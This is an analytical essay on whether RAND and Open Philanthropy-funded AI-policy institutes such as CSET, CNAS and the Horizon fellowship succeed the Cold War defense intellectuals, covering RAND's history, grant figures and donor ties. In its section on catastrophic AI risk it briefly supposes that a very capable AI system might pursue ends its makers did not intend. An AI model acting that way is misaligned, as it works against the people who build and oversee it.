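# RAND and Philanthropically Funded AI Think Tanks as Successors to the Cold War Defense Intellectuals

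## The defense intellectuals, RAND, and what it would mean to succeed them

The defense intellectuals were civilian analysts who advised the United States government on nuclear strategy and defense spending from the late 1940s to the 1960s. Many of them worked at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California, probably the best-known American think tank (an organisation outside government that researches and advises on policy). Since 2022 RAND has built a large programme on advanced artificial intelligence, partly with gifts from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which has also paid for new AI-policy institutes and for fellows in government. Civilians are again offering to think through a dangerous technology that a rival power is also developing, as the defense intellectuals did with nuclear weapons. How far they can be called successors depends on what the earlier group was and what gave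 it its standing.

Carol Cohn, an outsider, wrote one of the best-known portraits of the defense intellectuals. She met a later generation of them in 1984, as one of 48 college teachers at a summer workshop on nuclear weapons, and then stayed among them for a year. *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn 1987) describes civilians who moved in and out of government, sometimes working as officials or consultants and sometimes at universities and think tanks. They worked on how to manage the arms race, how to deter the use of nuclear weapons, and how to fight a nuclear war if deterrence failed. In her view, their theory both informed American nuclear practice and made it look legitimate. Without the nuclear weapons, this description would fit many people in Washington, so applying the label to a new group calls for some care.

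Three names recur in accounts of the defense intellectuals. Bernard Brodie, a political scientist, argued in 1946 that the chief purpose of armed forces would from then on be to avert wars. Albert Wohlstetter led the study that showed how vulnerable American bombers were to attack at their overseas bases. Herman Kahn wrote in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) about how a country might fight a nuclear war and in some sense win it, and he became one of the models for Dr. Strangelove.

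Generals listened to the defense intellectuals partly because civilians had a record of being right. Late in the Second World War, the Army Air Forces hired scientists to get more out of their bombers in the Pacific. Prasad and Schneider write in *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* that the scientists proposed stripping the armour from the B-29, although doctrine held that an unprotected plane would fall to Japanese attack. The lighter planes flew faster, and more of them came home. By the end of the war, all the air units had their own departments for this kind of work.

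Nobody could check ideas about nuclear war by counting the planes that came home, because nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. A general's combat experience therefore counted for less than usual, and a mathematician who had thought hard about the problem could claim to know as much as anybody. Cohn gives a less flattering account of the civilians' authority, arguing that it rests on a language. She coined the word "technostrategic" for this language, which is built out of mathematical modelling and game theory (the formal study of choices whose results depend on what others choose). Larkin (2025) confirms this from the inside in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*. Larkin read Cohn as a student, became a nuclear scholar, and found that speaking the language gets newcomers into the conversation and then changes how they think. The two explanations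 are compatible. Civilians earned trust on problems with measurable results, and they kept that trust when they turned to nuclear war, where there were no results to measure.

### RAND from 1945 to the present

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who led the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep his scientists after the war. In September 1945 Franklin Collbohm, an executive at Douglas Aircraft, proposed a civilian research group to him, and Arnold quickly agreed. Project RAND (for "research and development") started work inside Douglas that December, and in May 1946 it published a preliminary design for a satellite. Douglas worried about employing people who advised the Air Force on hardware that the company hoped to sell. In May 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit corporation, with the Air Force as its main customer and starting capital from the Ford Foundation.

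RAND recruited from many fields. The mathematician John Williams persuaded General Curtis LeMay, who supervised the project, that it needed social scientists as well as engineers, and in 1947 he held a conference in New York for possible recruits. Brodie came, as did the anthropologist Margaret Mead, the economist Charles Hitch and a screenwriter. Within two years RAND had assembled some 200 academics. The average age of the staff in 1950 was under 30. Colleagues harshly criticized one another's drafts before panels they called murder boards.

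These people hoped to build systems analysis, a method of comparing whole military systems by modelled cost and effect. In the first big attempt, the team worked through 400,000 configurations of bombs and bombers for an attack on the Soviet Union, looking for the most damage at the least cost. The attempt failed because the objective it optimised was too simple for the result to be of much use to war planners. Wohlstetter's later work on bomber bases gave the approach its reputation.

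RAND's expansion into social policy began with a dispute between its president and its board. In 1965 a federal education official asked RAND to study teaching techniques. Collbohm, by then its president, refused because he preferred to stay with military analysis. The board disagreed and forced him out in 1967. Under his successor, the economist Henry Rowen, social science grew to almost half of RAND's projects by 1972.

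RAND's research also drew political opposition. In 1958 it published *Strategic Surrender*, a study of the conditions under which countries had surrendered in the past. Senators treated it as a plan for American surrender and voted 88 to 2 to forbid the use of federal money on any such study. Some years later, somebody leaked a RAND report on how rarely the New York City police disciplined their own officers, and pressure from the police unions forced RAND to withdraw its proposals. Prasad and Schneider think such episodes made RAND more cautious about what it published, and that its work became less original. Originality is hard to measure, but they can point to RAND's work in applied mathematics, which slowed to a trickle in the 1970s and stopped in the 1990s.

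RAND now has about 2,000 staff and took in $556 million in 2025. It has offices in the United States, Europe and Australia, and it lists health care, education and emerging technologies among its fields, along with national security. *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an issue of RAND's newsletter, illustrates this range. The lead item is about AI and the rivalry with China. The second is about staff turnover in the Pentagon's child care programme, where half of new workers leave within a year or so, and the third is about the federal debt.

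RAND continued its defense work throughout. According to Prasad and Schneider, large parts of its revenue in 2022 still came from contracts with the American military. RAND also operates four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), independent bodies that do research for the government under long-term agreements. One of them, Project AIR FORCE, is Project RAND under a later name. "Successor" is therefore a slightly odd word here, because it partly describes one organisation that has taken up a new subject.

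AI is not an entirely new subject for RAND. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw developed the Logic Theorist, often counted as the first AI program, partly at RAND in the 1950s, and RAND Europe (2025) dates RAND's research on the military implications of AI to the same decade. The word "successor" fits the newer institutes better than it fits RAND, since they have no Cold War past of their own.

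### Effective altruism, Open Philanthropy and the worry about AI

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Yascha Mounk, interviewing the movement's co-founder William MacAskill, called this idea both trivially true and controversial. Much of the controversy is about what people think the idea implies. Part of the movement gives priority to catastrophic risks, events that could kill a large share or all of humanity, because it believes even a small reduction in the chance of such an event is worth a great deal.

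Open Philanthropy developed alongside this movement and shares much of its thinking. The organization's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

The AI in question is frontier AI, which usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some writers use the term only for models whose capabilities could pose a severe risk to public safety, as Sophia Hatz (2025) does in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, following earlier policy work. The best model of ten years ago was a frontier model in the first sense but not the second, because it posed no such risk. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would go beyond the current frontier. Mitre and Predd, who run the AGI initiative that RAND started in December 2023, define AGI in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*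 as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks.

People who worry about catastrophe from AI have several risks in mind. Someone might use a model to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. A very capable system might pursue ends its makers did not intend. Governments might race each other and cut corners on safety, and the reasoning behind this last worry comes directly from the Cold War. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that a government which sees a conflict as a fight for existence may prefer a 10 percent chance of human extinction to a 99 percent chance of losing the war. It cites the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even.

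*AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter on the donors in this field, notes that they can get little feedback because the harms they fear may lie wholly in the future, where nobody can study them yet. The nuclear strategists had the same problem. The lack of feedback gives both groups a reason to rely on models and games, and makes both hard to correct.

### Who has drawn the comparison

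Experts and government officials regularly compare AI to nuclear weapons, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Comparisons between today's AI think tank analysts and the Cold War defense intellectuals seem to be rare.

Hatz's review is the best evidence for this in the scholarly literature. She collected 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI and sorted them into four groups, covering the early control of a new technology, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None of the groups concerns the strategists themselves, and the closest the review comes is a passing reference to the role of expert communities in arms control. Her criteria may explain some of this gap, since she left out works that made no recommendation about AI, which would have excluded a purely historical or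 sociological study of strategists. But writing on the defense intellectuals shows the same gap. Larkin was a fellow in technology and international security when she revisited Cohn's article in 2025, yet she applies "defense intellectuals" only to the nuclear world and does not mention AI.

When RAND's own people invoke its past, they mostly mean its methods. The newsletter on the AGI race opens with the prisoner's dilemma, a thought experiment that RAND researchers developed in the 1950s. Each of two captured partners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both kept silent. The newsletter suggests that Washington and Beijing could face the same problem. Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) makes the parallel explicit and proposes applying game theory to the approach to AGI as earlier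 analysts applied it to nuclear weapons. Mitre and Predd invoke the past more loosely, writing that their initiative runs on debate and disagreement "in the best of RAND traditions", which seems to refer to the murder boards more than to the mathematics.

*RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), published in December 2023, is an interview from that June with Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive since 2022. Jordan Schneider observed that early RAND had invented new methods because it was trying to prevent a nuclear holocaust, and asked how it was keeping up that tradition now that people again spoke of existential risk. Matheny named RAND's work on decision-making under deep uncertainty, which looks for choices that hold up reasonably well when nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities of the outcomes. He also named the Delphi method, an older RAND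 technique for collecting experts' forecasts in a way that limits groupthink. He said that if he had a year for his own research, he would look for guardrails on AI and synthetic biology comparable to those on nuclear technology.

He said RAND had just under 100 Soviet specialists at the height of the Cold War and about 30 China specialists at the time of the interview, and he wanted something like the earlier scale. His claim that RAND had partly lost a capacity it once had is more modest than a claim to succeed the defense intellectuals, and easier to check. The interview's sponsors are also slight evidence of a connection to that earlier generation. They were a foundation named after Andrew Marshall, who went from RAND to run the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, and a centre at the Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded.

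Writers outside RAND use the comparison in different ways. Rosenblatt and Berg (2025), in *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, cite Kahn as a precedent for facing AI risk and want to revive his attitude. Leaders at first dismissed him as alarmist, they write, but he was right that hoping for the best is no plan. *Where's Today's Dr. Strangelove?*, an opinion piece in Splice Today, contrasts the serious though flawed analysis that preceded the Vietnam War, such as Thomas Schelling's game theory of bombing, with a war on Iran that began with little planning. On that view the old strategists have no real successors, though the piece does not claim that having them would guarantee good sense.

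Critics of the AI-safety world think it has broken with the Cold War defense intellectuals, whom others see as its predecessors. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Cold War risk analysis, including the analysis of nuclear systems, established the thresholds of acceptable harm that engineers still use to judge safety-critical and defense systems. The paper argues that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have replaced such thresholds with looser ones of their own, citing an arms race and speculative dangers. If that is correct, the newer groups have taken over the defense intellectuals' role of judging how much risk is acceptable but have abandoned their standards for doing so.

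Prasad and Schneider doubt that anyone can recreate early RAND. They write that its lessons about talent and intellectual freedom still hold, but that the conditions that produced it are gone, because no branch of the military now writes think tanks enormous blank cheques to beat the Soviets. Schneider also asked Matheny about carrying on the tradition, so he presumably thinks that parts of it can survive, which seems a sensible view. Much of the explicit talk of lineage comes from RAND, which has an obvious interest in mentioning its past.

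### Four tests of continuity

RAND and the AI think tanks are successors to the defense intellectuals in more than name only if they inherited something that defined them. That could be who funds the work and on what terms, who does it and how they enter government, the methods and doctrines they use, or the way their analysis reaches decision-makers. Continuity in one of these areas does not establish continuity in the others.

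The Air Force was an unusual patron because it could act on the advice it paid for, and it often had a favourite answer. RAND did not always give it that answer. When the Air Force commissioned a study to show that the Navy's Polaris missiles were inferior to its own bombers for delivering nuclear weapons, RAND's analysts concluded that Polaris was better. For an AI think tank, succeeding RAND in substance would mean having steady money, analysts who are free to choose their questions, and at least a few findings that the funder would rather not have had. A foundation that gives generously but only ever gets back what it already believed resembles the Air Force in little besides the amount it spends. Even a very permissive foundation relies on others to act on the advice it pays for, which makes it more like an advocate than a customer.

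Shared conviction among the staff would not break the pattern, because early RAND had plenty of it. Prasad and Schneider quote the historian Alex Abella's remark that RAND did not need to test recruits for ideological correctness, since the people who came already believed in the struggle with the Soviet Union. How analysts got from the think tank into office matters more. Robert McNamara took RAND people into the Pentagon in 1961 because he wanted their skills. Matheny has moved in and out of government in the way Cohn described, but so have many people in Washington. He has held posts at the White House and, as ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* records, has led the intelligence agencies' advanced research arm and a Georgetown University centre that he founded. The Cold War pattern holds where officials pick analysts for a skill they have shown elsewhere and the government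 employs them. It has changed at a sensitive point if a donor picks the analysts or pays their salaries while they serve, however able they are.

Any economics student can draw a prisoner's dilemma with the United States and China as the players. The defense intellectuals' method will have carried over only if a model or a game leads analysts to conclusions they would not have reached by talking. A doctrine must also guide policy. Deterrence helped officials decide which weapons to buy and how to protect them, and a doctrine for AI would need to settle similar choices about chips, laboratories or agreements with China. RAND has produced candidates. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) proposes that the United States put avoiding disaster on the way to AGI ahead of winning the race, which is close to Brodie's view in 1946.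 But a strategy becomes a doctrine only when a government plans by it. AI analysts could also inherit the old method's faults. The early bomber calculation failed even though the analysts knew a good deal about bombers, and the inputs to a model of an AGI race are much less certain.

The last test requires documentary evidence. In the 1950s RAND's analysts took the bomber-bases study to the secretary of defense over a commander's objections, and the secretary accepted it. A historian can name the study, the decision and the general who objected. The equivalent for AI would be a specific finding that appears in an order, budget or rule that officials would not otherwise have adopted. Briefings, testimony and contacts in government are evidence of access, but a think tank can have access without affecting policy. Its people can also help write policy because they happen to be present, without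 using its research. They might then have as much influence as Wohlstetter had, but without the studies that were supposed to justify it.

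## Who pays for RAND's AI research, and on what terms

Arnold and LeMay gathered RAND's first $10 million from unspent war funds, and the Ford Foundation soon added to it. At the start, the Air Force supplied 95 percent of RAND's outside funding, according to Prasad and Schneider, who take their figures from Bruce Smith's 1966 study of RAND.

According to the same study, Air Force contracts took up 56 percent of RAND's capacity in the 1950s and other sponsors 7 percent, leaving 37 percent for research RAND chose itself. RAND paid for this research out of the profits on its contracts, so the Air Force indirectly funded a good deal of work it had not requested.

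Department heads spent their budgets as they saw fit, on staff as well as projects. The mathematics department hired an anthropologist. Mathematicians modelling how drugs flow through the bloodstream stumbled on a way to solve a class of differential equations, which later helped researchers understand the trajectories of intercontinental missiles. RAND also paid the mathematician John von Neumann $200 a month, an average salary at the time, for whatever thoughts about a general theory of war he had while shaving. A contract that specified a study in advance would probably not have paid for any of this.

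RAND's experience when its funding terms changed is the best reason to think that those terms mattered more than the total. The Air Force's budget shrank between 1955 and 1960, while RAND contradicted the service over Polaris and then, in 1959, over the B-70 bomber. That year the Air Force froze RAND's budget, and Prasad and Schneider presume that both the cuts and the quarrels played a part. By then the Air Force's share of RAND's outside funding was down to 68 percent. RAND found new customers, including NASA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health, and kept growing, but it lost much of its freedom. Each client had its own standards and its own tolerance for RAND's freewheeling habits, new contracts took more effort to start, and administration grew. Prasad and Schneider blame this diversification for RAND's loss of its edge, but they also mention the eventual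 departure of its first leading scientists, so the new terms cannot explain everything.

### Open Philanthropy's gifts

RAND's ordinary contracts now leave little room for that sort of freedom. According to the notes to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements*, a contract sets out the work, its stages and the due date for the final report. Foundations sometimes buy research in much the same way. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* describes an early example, a $103,000 grant that RAND requested for a report on legalising marijuana.

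The AI money came on much looser terms. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he put it into a training programme in technology policy and a research fund on emerging technology and security. Open Philanthropy said it was impressed by his past work in government and at Georgetown. It already had some idea of how he would use the money because it had also paid for almost all of the Georgetown centre he founded, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

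Matheny spread the next gift more widely, adding RAND's graduate school and a new centre for China studies to the uses he had chosen before, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. He was still choosing the uses as late as May 2025, the date of *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. For the gift of September 2025, Open Philanthropy instead named the project. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, an entry in a database that copies grant records, does not mention Matheny's discretion and describes $10 million over three years for Canary, a RAND project that develops ways of evaluating AI systems and tests them for dangerous capabilities.

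| Date | RAND fiscal year | Amount | Who chose the use | Use | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 2023 | $5.5M | Matheny | Training programme, research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | 2024 | $10.5M | Matheny | Training programme, graduate school, China centre, research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2024 | 2024 | $2.5M | Matheny | Training programme, research fund | Open Philanthropy |
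| July 2024 | 2024 | $5M | Matheny | Several initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2024 | 2024 | $6M | Matheny | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | 2025 | $2.5M | Matheny | Same four uses as October 2023 | Good Ventures |
| September 2025 | 2025 | $10M over three years | Open Philanthropy | Canary | Longterm Wiki |

The six discretionary gifts total $32 million, or $42 million with Canary. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reports that Moskovitz and Tuna had given away more than $4 billion by late 2025, so the $42 million is about 1 percent of their giving. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds work on AI risk, provided about $1 million for the Technology and Security Policy Center in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

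Open Philanthropy made a separate gift for biosecurity in 2023, also at Matheny's discretion. Politico reported it as $10 million, but by May 2024 Open Philanthropy listed it as $14 million. Open Philanthropy's figure is the better evidence because it knows what it paid. One guess is that it added to the gift after Politico's report. Using the $14 million figure, the total for AI and biosecurity is $56 million.

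### The donor's share of RAND and of its AI work

RAND's fiscal year runs from October to September. Four of the AI gifts, worth $24 million in total, fell in fiscal 2024 and equaled 4.7 percent of that year's revenue of $510.7 million. The two gifts in fiscal 2025 totaled $12.5 million, or 2.2 percent of $555.7 million. Only the first gift fell in fiscal 2023, and it equaled less than 2 percent of RAND's revenue, which was more than $350 million. These percentages are based on the sums awarded, which RAND may spend over several years. Even with the whole biosecurity gift added, the fiscal 2024 share would be under 8 percent.

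RAND received $426 million from contracts and grants in fiscal 2025. Federal agencies supplied 92 percent of the American part of that, so RAND as a whole does not depend on Open Philanthropy's money.

Even a few percent of RAND's budget pays for many researchers. RAND spent $464.5 million in fiscal 2024, roughly $230,000 for each of its 2,000 or so staff. At that rate, $24 million pays for about 100 people for a year. If they all worked on AI policy, they would make a sizeable institute, though they would be hard to notice if spread evenly across RAND's work on health care, schools and air bases.

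RAND does not publish budgets for its AI centers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its AI work the gifts pay for. The August 2024 gift went entirely to the Technology and Security Policy Center, where it would have covered about 26 people for a year at the same rate. Matheny divided most of the other gifts between AI work and related projects such as the graduate school, but neither he nor the funder has published the proportions. The centers may well have government clients too. RAND's *How We're Funded* lists the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the British technology ministry among the funders for fiscal 2025, but gives no amounts. Open Philanthropy's share of a given center's funding could be a fifth or nearly all.

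RAND's accounts for fiscal 2024 show $32.7 million in contributions from all donors for all purposes. Open Philanthropy awarded RAND AI gifts equal to almost three quarters of that amount in the same twelve months, although RAND may have recorded some of them in another year or under grants. This one donor may therefore have supplied most of RAND's gifts for a time.

In fiscal 2025, contributions nearly tripled, to $96.7 million, while income from contracts and grants stayed flat. The AI gifts in the table account for at most 13 percent of those contributions. RAND also reports that one unnamed donor owed about 68 percent of the promised gifts outstanding at the end of the year, or some $35 million, far more than the Canary gift. Either RAND has found another very large donor, or Open Philanthropy had promised it money beyond the AI gifts in the table.

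Donors' money reserved for Global and Emerging Risks, the division that houses much of RAND's AI work, more than doubled over the year to $18.6 million. This figure is an unspent balance, so it is a poor measure of the division's annual budget, and it does not show who gave the money.

### How much free money RAND has

Prasad and Schneider conclude that the conditions of 1950s RAND cannot be replicated. Matheny was more hopeful when Schneider interviewed him for ChinaTalk in 2023. Asked about the loss of unrestricted Air Force funding, he conceded that unconstrained money made up a smaller share of RAND's budget than it used to, but said RAND had as much of it as before in absolute terms, or even more. He credited foundations and some especially ambitious work for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment.

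Prasad and Schneider are right about the share. To set aside 37 percent of its effort today, RAND would need about $200 million a year. The contributions it received in fiscal 2025 totaled less than half of that, and donors had restricted many of them to specific purposes.

Matheny's claim about absolute amounts is harder to check, because he gave no figures and a dollar in 1950 bought more than ten times what it buys now. Staff numbers allow a fairer comparison. He put early RAND at about 500 employees, so its free capacity would have been around 185 people. RAND would now need roughly $50 million a year to employ that many. The contributions it received were below that in fiscal 2024 and nearly double it in fiscal 2025. By this very rough estimate, his claim was overstated when he made it, unless the Net Assessment money was large, but it may have become true since.

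He also doubts that early RAND was as free as its admirers think. In staff memos from the late 1940s and 1950s, he found that many of the writers felt they were mechanically producing analysis nobody would need. This is a useful corrective, although people can grumble about their work even in a very good organisation.

The bigger difference is in who has freedom and what they can use it for. In the 1950s researchers across RAND's departments had it, and a mathematician could use it to work on geometry. RAND's fellows in technology and security policy decide how to spend about 80 percent of their time, which is very generous for a research job, but RAND hires them to work in a field that its donor also cares about. RAND's four FFRDCs bring in steadier money than ordinary contracts do, and in that respect they are the closest thing it has to the old Air Force arrangement, but their work follows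 priorities set with the secretaries of the departments that pay.

The Office of Net Assessment soon proved a fragile source of funding. The Pentagon set it up in 1973 as an internal think tank that looks decades ahead. It often backed high-risk research that others in the Pentagon were unlikely to undertake, The New York Times (2025) reported, and some of its studies had only one or two readers. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the office's research budget at roughly $20 million and its staff at about a dozen. On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to reassign all the office's staff and cancel the related contracts, in a memo quoted in Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). He also asked for a plan to rebuild the office. The Pentagon later restored it with a smaller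 budget.

RAND still lists the office among its funders for fiscal 2025, but that year began more than five months before the memo, so the listing does not show that RAND's work for the office continued afterward. Even before the closure, the office's entire research budget, which covered all its contractors, was smaller than Open Philanthropy's AI gifts to RAND in fiscal 2024. Private donors have probably become RAND's main source of money it can use freely, both because they have given more and because the office, the Pentagon's most adventurous customer, has less to spend.

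### Who owns the question

Matheny's rule is that sponsors own the question because they pay for the research, but RAND owns the results and takes no direction on what they should be. RAND often tells a sponsor before starting that it is asking the wrong question, and Matheny estimates that RAND persuades the sponsor to accept a better framing about a third of the time.

The Polaris study is the best example of the rule working, yet the Air Force could still freeze RAND's budget in 1959. Owning the results protects a study from its sponsor, but it doesn't secure RAND's funding for the following year.

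Matheny, rather than a sponsor, decides what RAND studies with a discretionary gift, and RAND owns the results as usual. On paper this gives RAND more freedom than any contract allows, and it resembles the third of RAND's capacity that the Air Force once let it direct itself. RAND presents this freedom as a strength, saying that philanthropy lets it take on problems too big, complex or new for its clients.

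The rule guards against sponsors who press for particular findings, but a donor has little need to do that. It can influence the research by choosing whom to fund and whether to keep funding them. Open Philanthropy made all the discretionary AI gifts through its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, on the recommendation of its own AI-policy staff. It gave Matheny the money because the staff admired his earlier work, and it could reasonably expect similar work from him. Most foundations that back people rather than projects work like this, and there is nothing improper about it. But it means a donor can have a large say in which subjects RAND studies, even if RAND reaches its findings independently.

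Open Philanthropy gave the money in seven instalments over about two and a half years. If RAND expected more, it had a reason to keep the donor happy that an endowment of the same size would not have created. The grant records contain no evidence that this affected any study. Matheny also seems to have had real discretion, since he spent some of an AI-risk donor's money on China studies and a graduate school.

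A gift also comes without a client who needs the answer. The research that early RAND chose for itself had the same weakness, though RAND could try it out in its next study for the Air Force. Canary is closer to the ordinary arrangement, because Open Philanthropy has said what the money is for. The rule can work there as Matheny describes it, where the donor owns the question and RAND owns the results.

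### What the patrons wanted

The Air Force flew bombers and competed with the Navy for the nuclear mission, so its interests were easy to see. Everyone could tell when RAND published something the Air Force didn't welcome.

Open Philanthropy's main interest is its belief that research and policy can make an AI catastrophe less likely. The nearest equivalent to the Polaris study would be a RAND finding that some danger is smaller than the donor supposed, which would most likely appear in RAND's technical studies of AI risk. Unlike the Air Force, which could hardly welcome the news that it had the wrong weapon, a donor of this kind might even welcome such a finding, since it could move its money to a worse danger.

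The donor also has financial and personal ties to AI companies. Coacci reports that Moskovitz and Tuna's philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit arm in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, which is one of OpenAI's main competitors. Fortune (2025) reported in February that Anthropic had hired him. The Washington Examiner reports that Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021.

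In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns. The Washington Examiner reported that he did this to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy made $29.5 million of its AI gifts to RAND before 2025, while he still held the stake himself.

The transfer addresses the simplest worry, that RAND's research might make its benefactor richer. But the philanthropy still has an interest in the company, because the more Anthropic is worth, the more money there may be to give away. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Anthropic had a valuation of $965 billion and had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Unless the vehicle has sold its shares, they are probably worth well over $500 million now.

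The Air Force could easily work out which answer on Polaris would help its budget, but it is much less clear what a donor with a stake in Anthropic would want RAND to find. Strict safety rules would cost Anthropic money, but they might cost its competitors more. Alarming research could lead to regulation that slows the whole industry, or it could make a company with a reputation for caution look like the safest choice. The donor's convictions therefore seem to explain the gifts better than its investments do, especially as Tuna was funding AI safety research long before ChatGPT, when there was much less money to be made from AI.

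In a mostly critical article, the Washington Examiner concedes that a think tank's ties to a donor do not prove that the donor dictated anyone's opinions, and notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. That description fits Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND rather well. This kind of influence is harder to detect than the kind of pressure the Air Force applied, because there may never be a disagreement for a historian to find.

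## New AI-policy institutes and the placing of their staff in government

RAND had been advising the government for more than seventy years when Open Philanthropy began funding its work on AI. Open Philanthropy had less to build on elsewhere in Washington. Between 2017 and 2022, it paid to found one institute, funded AI research at another, and started a program to train specialists and place them in government offices that had few. Each step helped the next because institutes train people as well as publish reports, and some of those people go into government or train others to do so.

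### Founding CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a large grant by the donor's standards at the time. Open Philanthropy explained its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected governments to face more and more decisions about AI, and thought the results would depend partly on the quality of the advice they got. It also thought that national-security officials cared too much about being ahead in technology and too little about accidents and arms races. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, had made that case in his report *Technology Roulette*, which Open Philanthropy had paid for in 2017 through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Open Philanthropy later paid for Danzig to take the report's ideas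 to officials.

The new centre, CSET, needed people whom officials would take seriously. Open Philanthropy asked people in defense and intelligence about Jason Matheny, its founding director, and concluded that he was respected in those fields. His founding team included a former senior CIA analyst, a former Pentagon cyber planner, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy. One of CSET's declared goals was to prepare its staff for important policy jobs. Open Philanthropy had hoped from the start that CSET staff would move into government, as some later did.

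Open Philanthropy also listed ways the grant could go wrong. CSET might draw so much attention to AI that the government regulated it too early and did harm. This concern does not fit well with the later portrayal of the donor as bent on regulation. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He went to the White House in March 2021, and five months later the centre received another $38.9 million, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*.

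By then CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. Dewey Murdick, its new director, said the funding let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. RAND's department heads had similar freedom in the 1950s. Former CSET staff already worked at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress.

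CSET put the 2021 increase at $42 million and expected the money to last through 2025. Open Philanthropy's three listed grants to the centre total $101.9 million. Other donors gave much less, and their largest recorded gift is the $3 million for work on AI and cybersecurity listed in the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* in March 2022. CSET was therefore about as dependent on one patron as early RAND was on the Air Force.

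### Paying for AI work at CNAS

A donor can get work started faster at a think tank that already has a reputation. Open Philanthropy's early AI grants to CNAS were small enough to be trials. One grant of $24,350 paid for planning. *Center for a New American Security — Risks from Militarized AI* describes another, of $101,187, that paid for American, Russian, Chinese and European experts to look for ways to keep military AI from accidentally starting a conflict. In October 2020 Open Philanthropy gave $116,744 for the work of one researcher, Paul Scharre, who had already written a well-known book on autonomous weapons.

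Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* lists the next grant, which was more than forty times as large, at $5.1 million over three years from July 2022. Good Ventures lists a further $8.3 million over three years after that, bringing the total for the five grants to $13.7 million. CNAS also has other backers for this kind of work. Carnegie Corporation's *Center for a New American Security* records a 2024 grant that helps pay for unofficial talks with China and Russia on military AI.

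Funding a single post is cheaper still. In December 2021 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $246,564 for a fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy, and it renewed the grant the following year. But a researcher at a university or think tank can only advise an official who is willing to listen, while someone who works in the official's own office is present when the question comes up.

### Training fellows and finding them offices

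Remco Zwetsloot ran CSET's research on the AI workforce and helped hire its staff. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, he said, and it was usually easier to teach a policy person the basics of AI. He wanted a programme that would give technical people a first job in policy. He had no nonprofit of his own, so Open Philanthropy hosted the project for a trial round. In 2022 it became a separate organisation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

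Horizon fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how the government works and how to write for policymakers. Then they approach offices and think tanks, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. If a host and a fellow agree, the fellow works there full time for up to two years. Horizon pays the salary, and the host directs the work. A senator's office with a tight budget has a strong reason to accept a specialist it doesn't have to pay, and Horizon finds a place for nearly every fellow.

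The programme at first mostly gave research institutes extra staff. Open Philanthropy spent $2.87 million on the first class of 15, who started in 2022. Ten went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal departments and agencies, and two to the Senate.

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) found Horizon fellows working on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on most for AI legislation. Another fellow worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing companies that develop advanced AI. Others worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, or at RAND and CSET.

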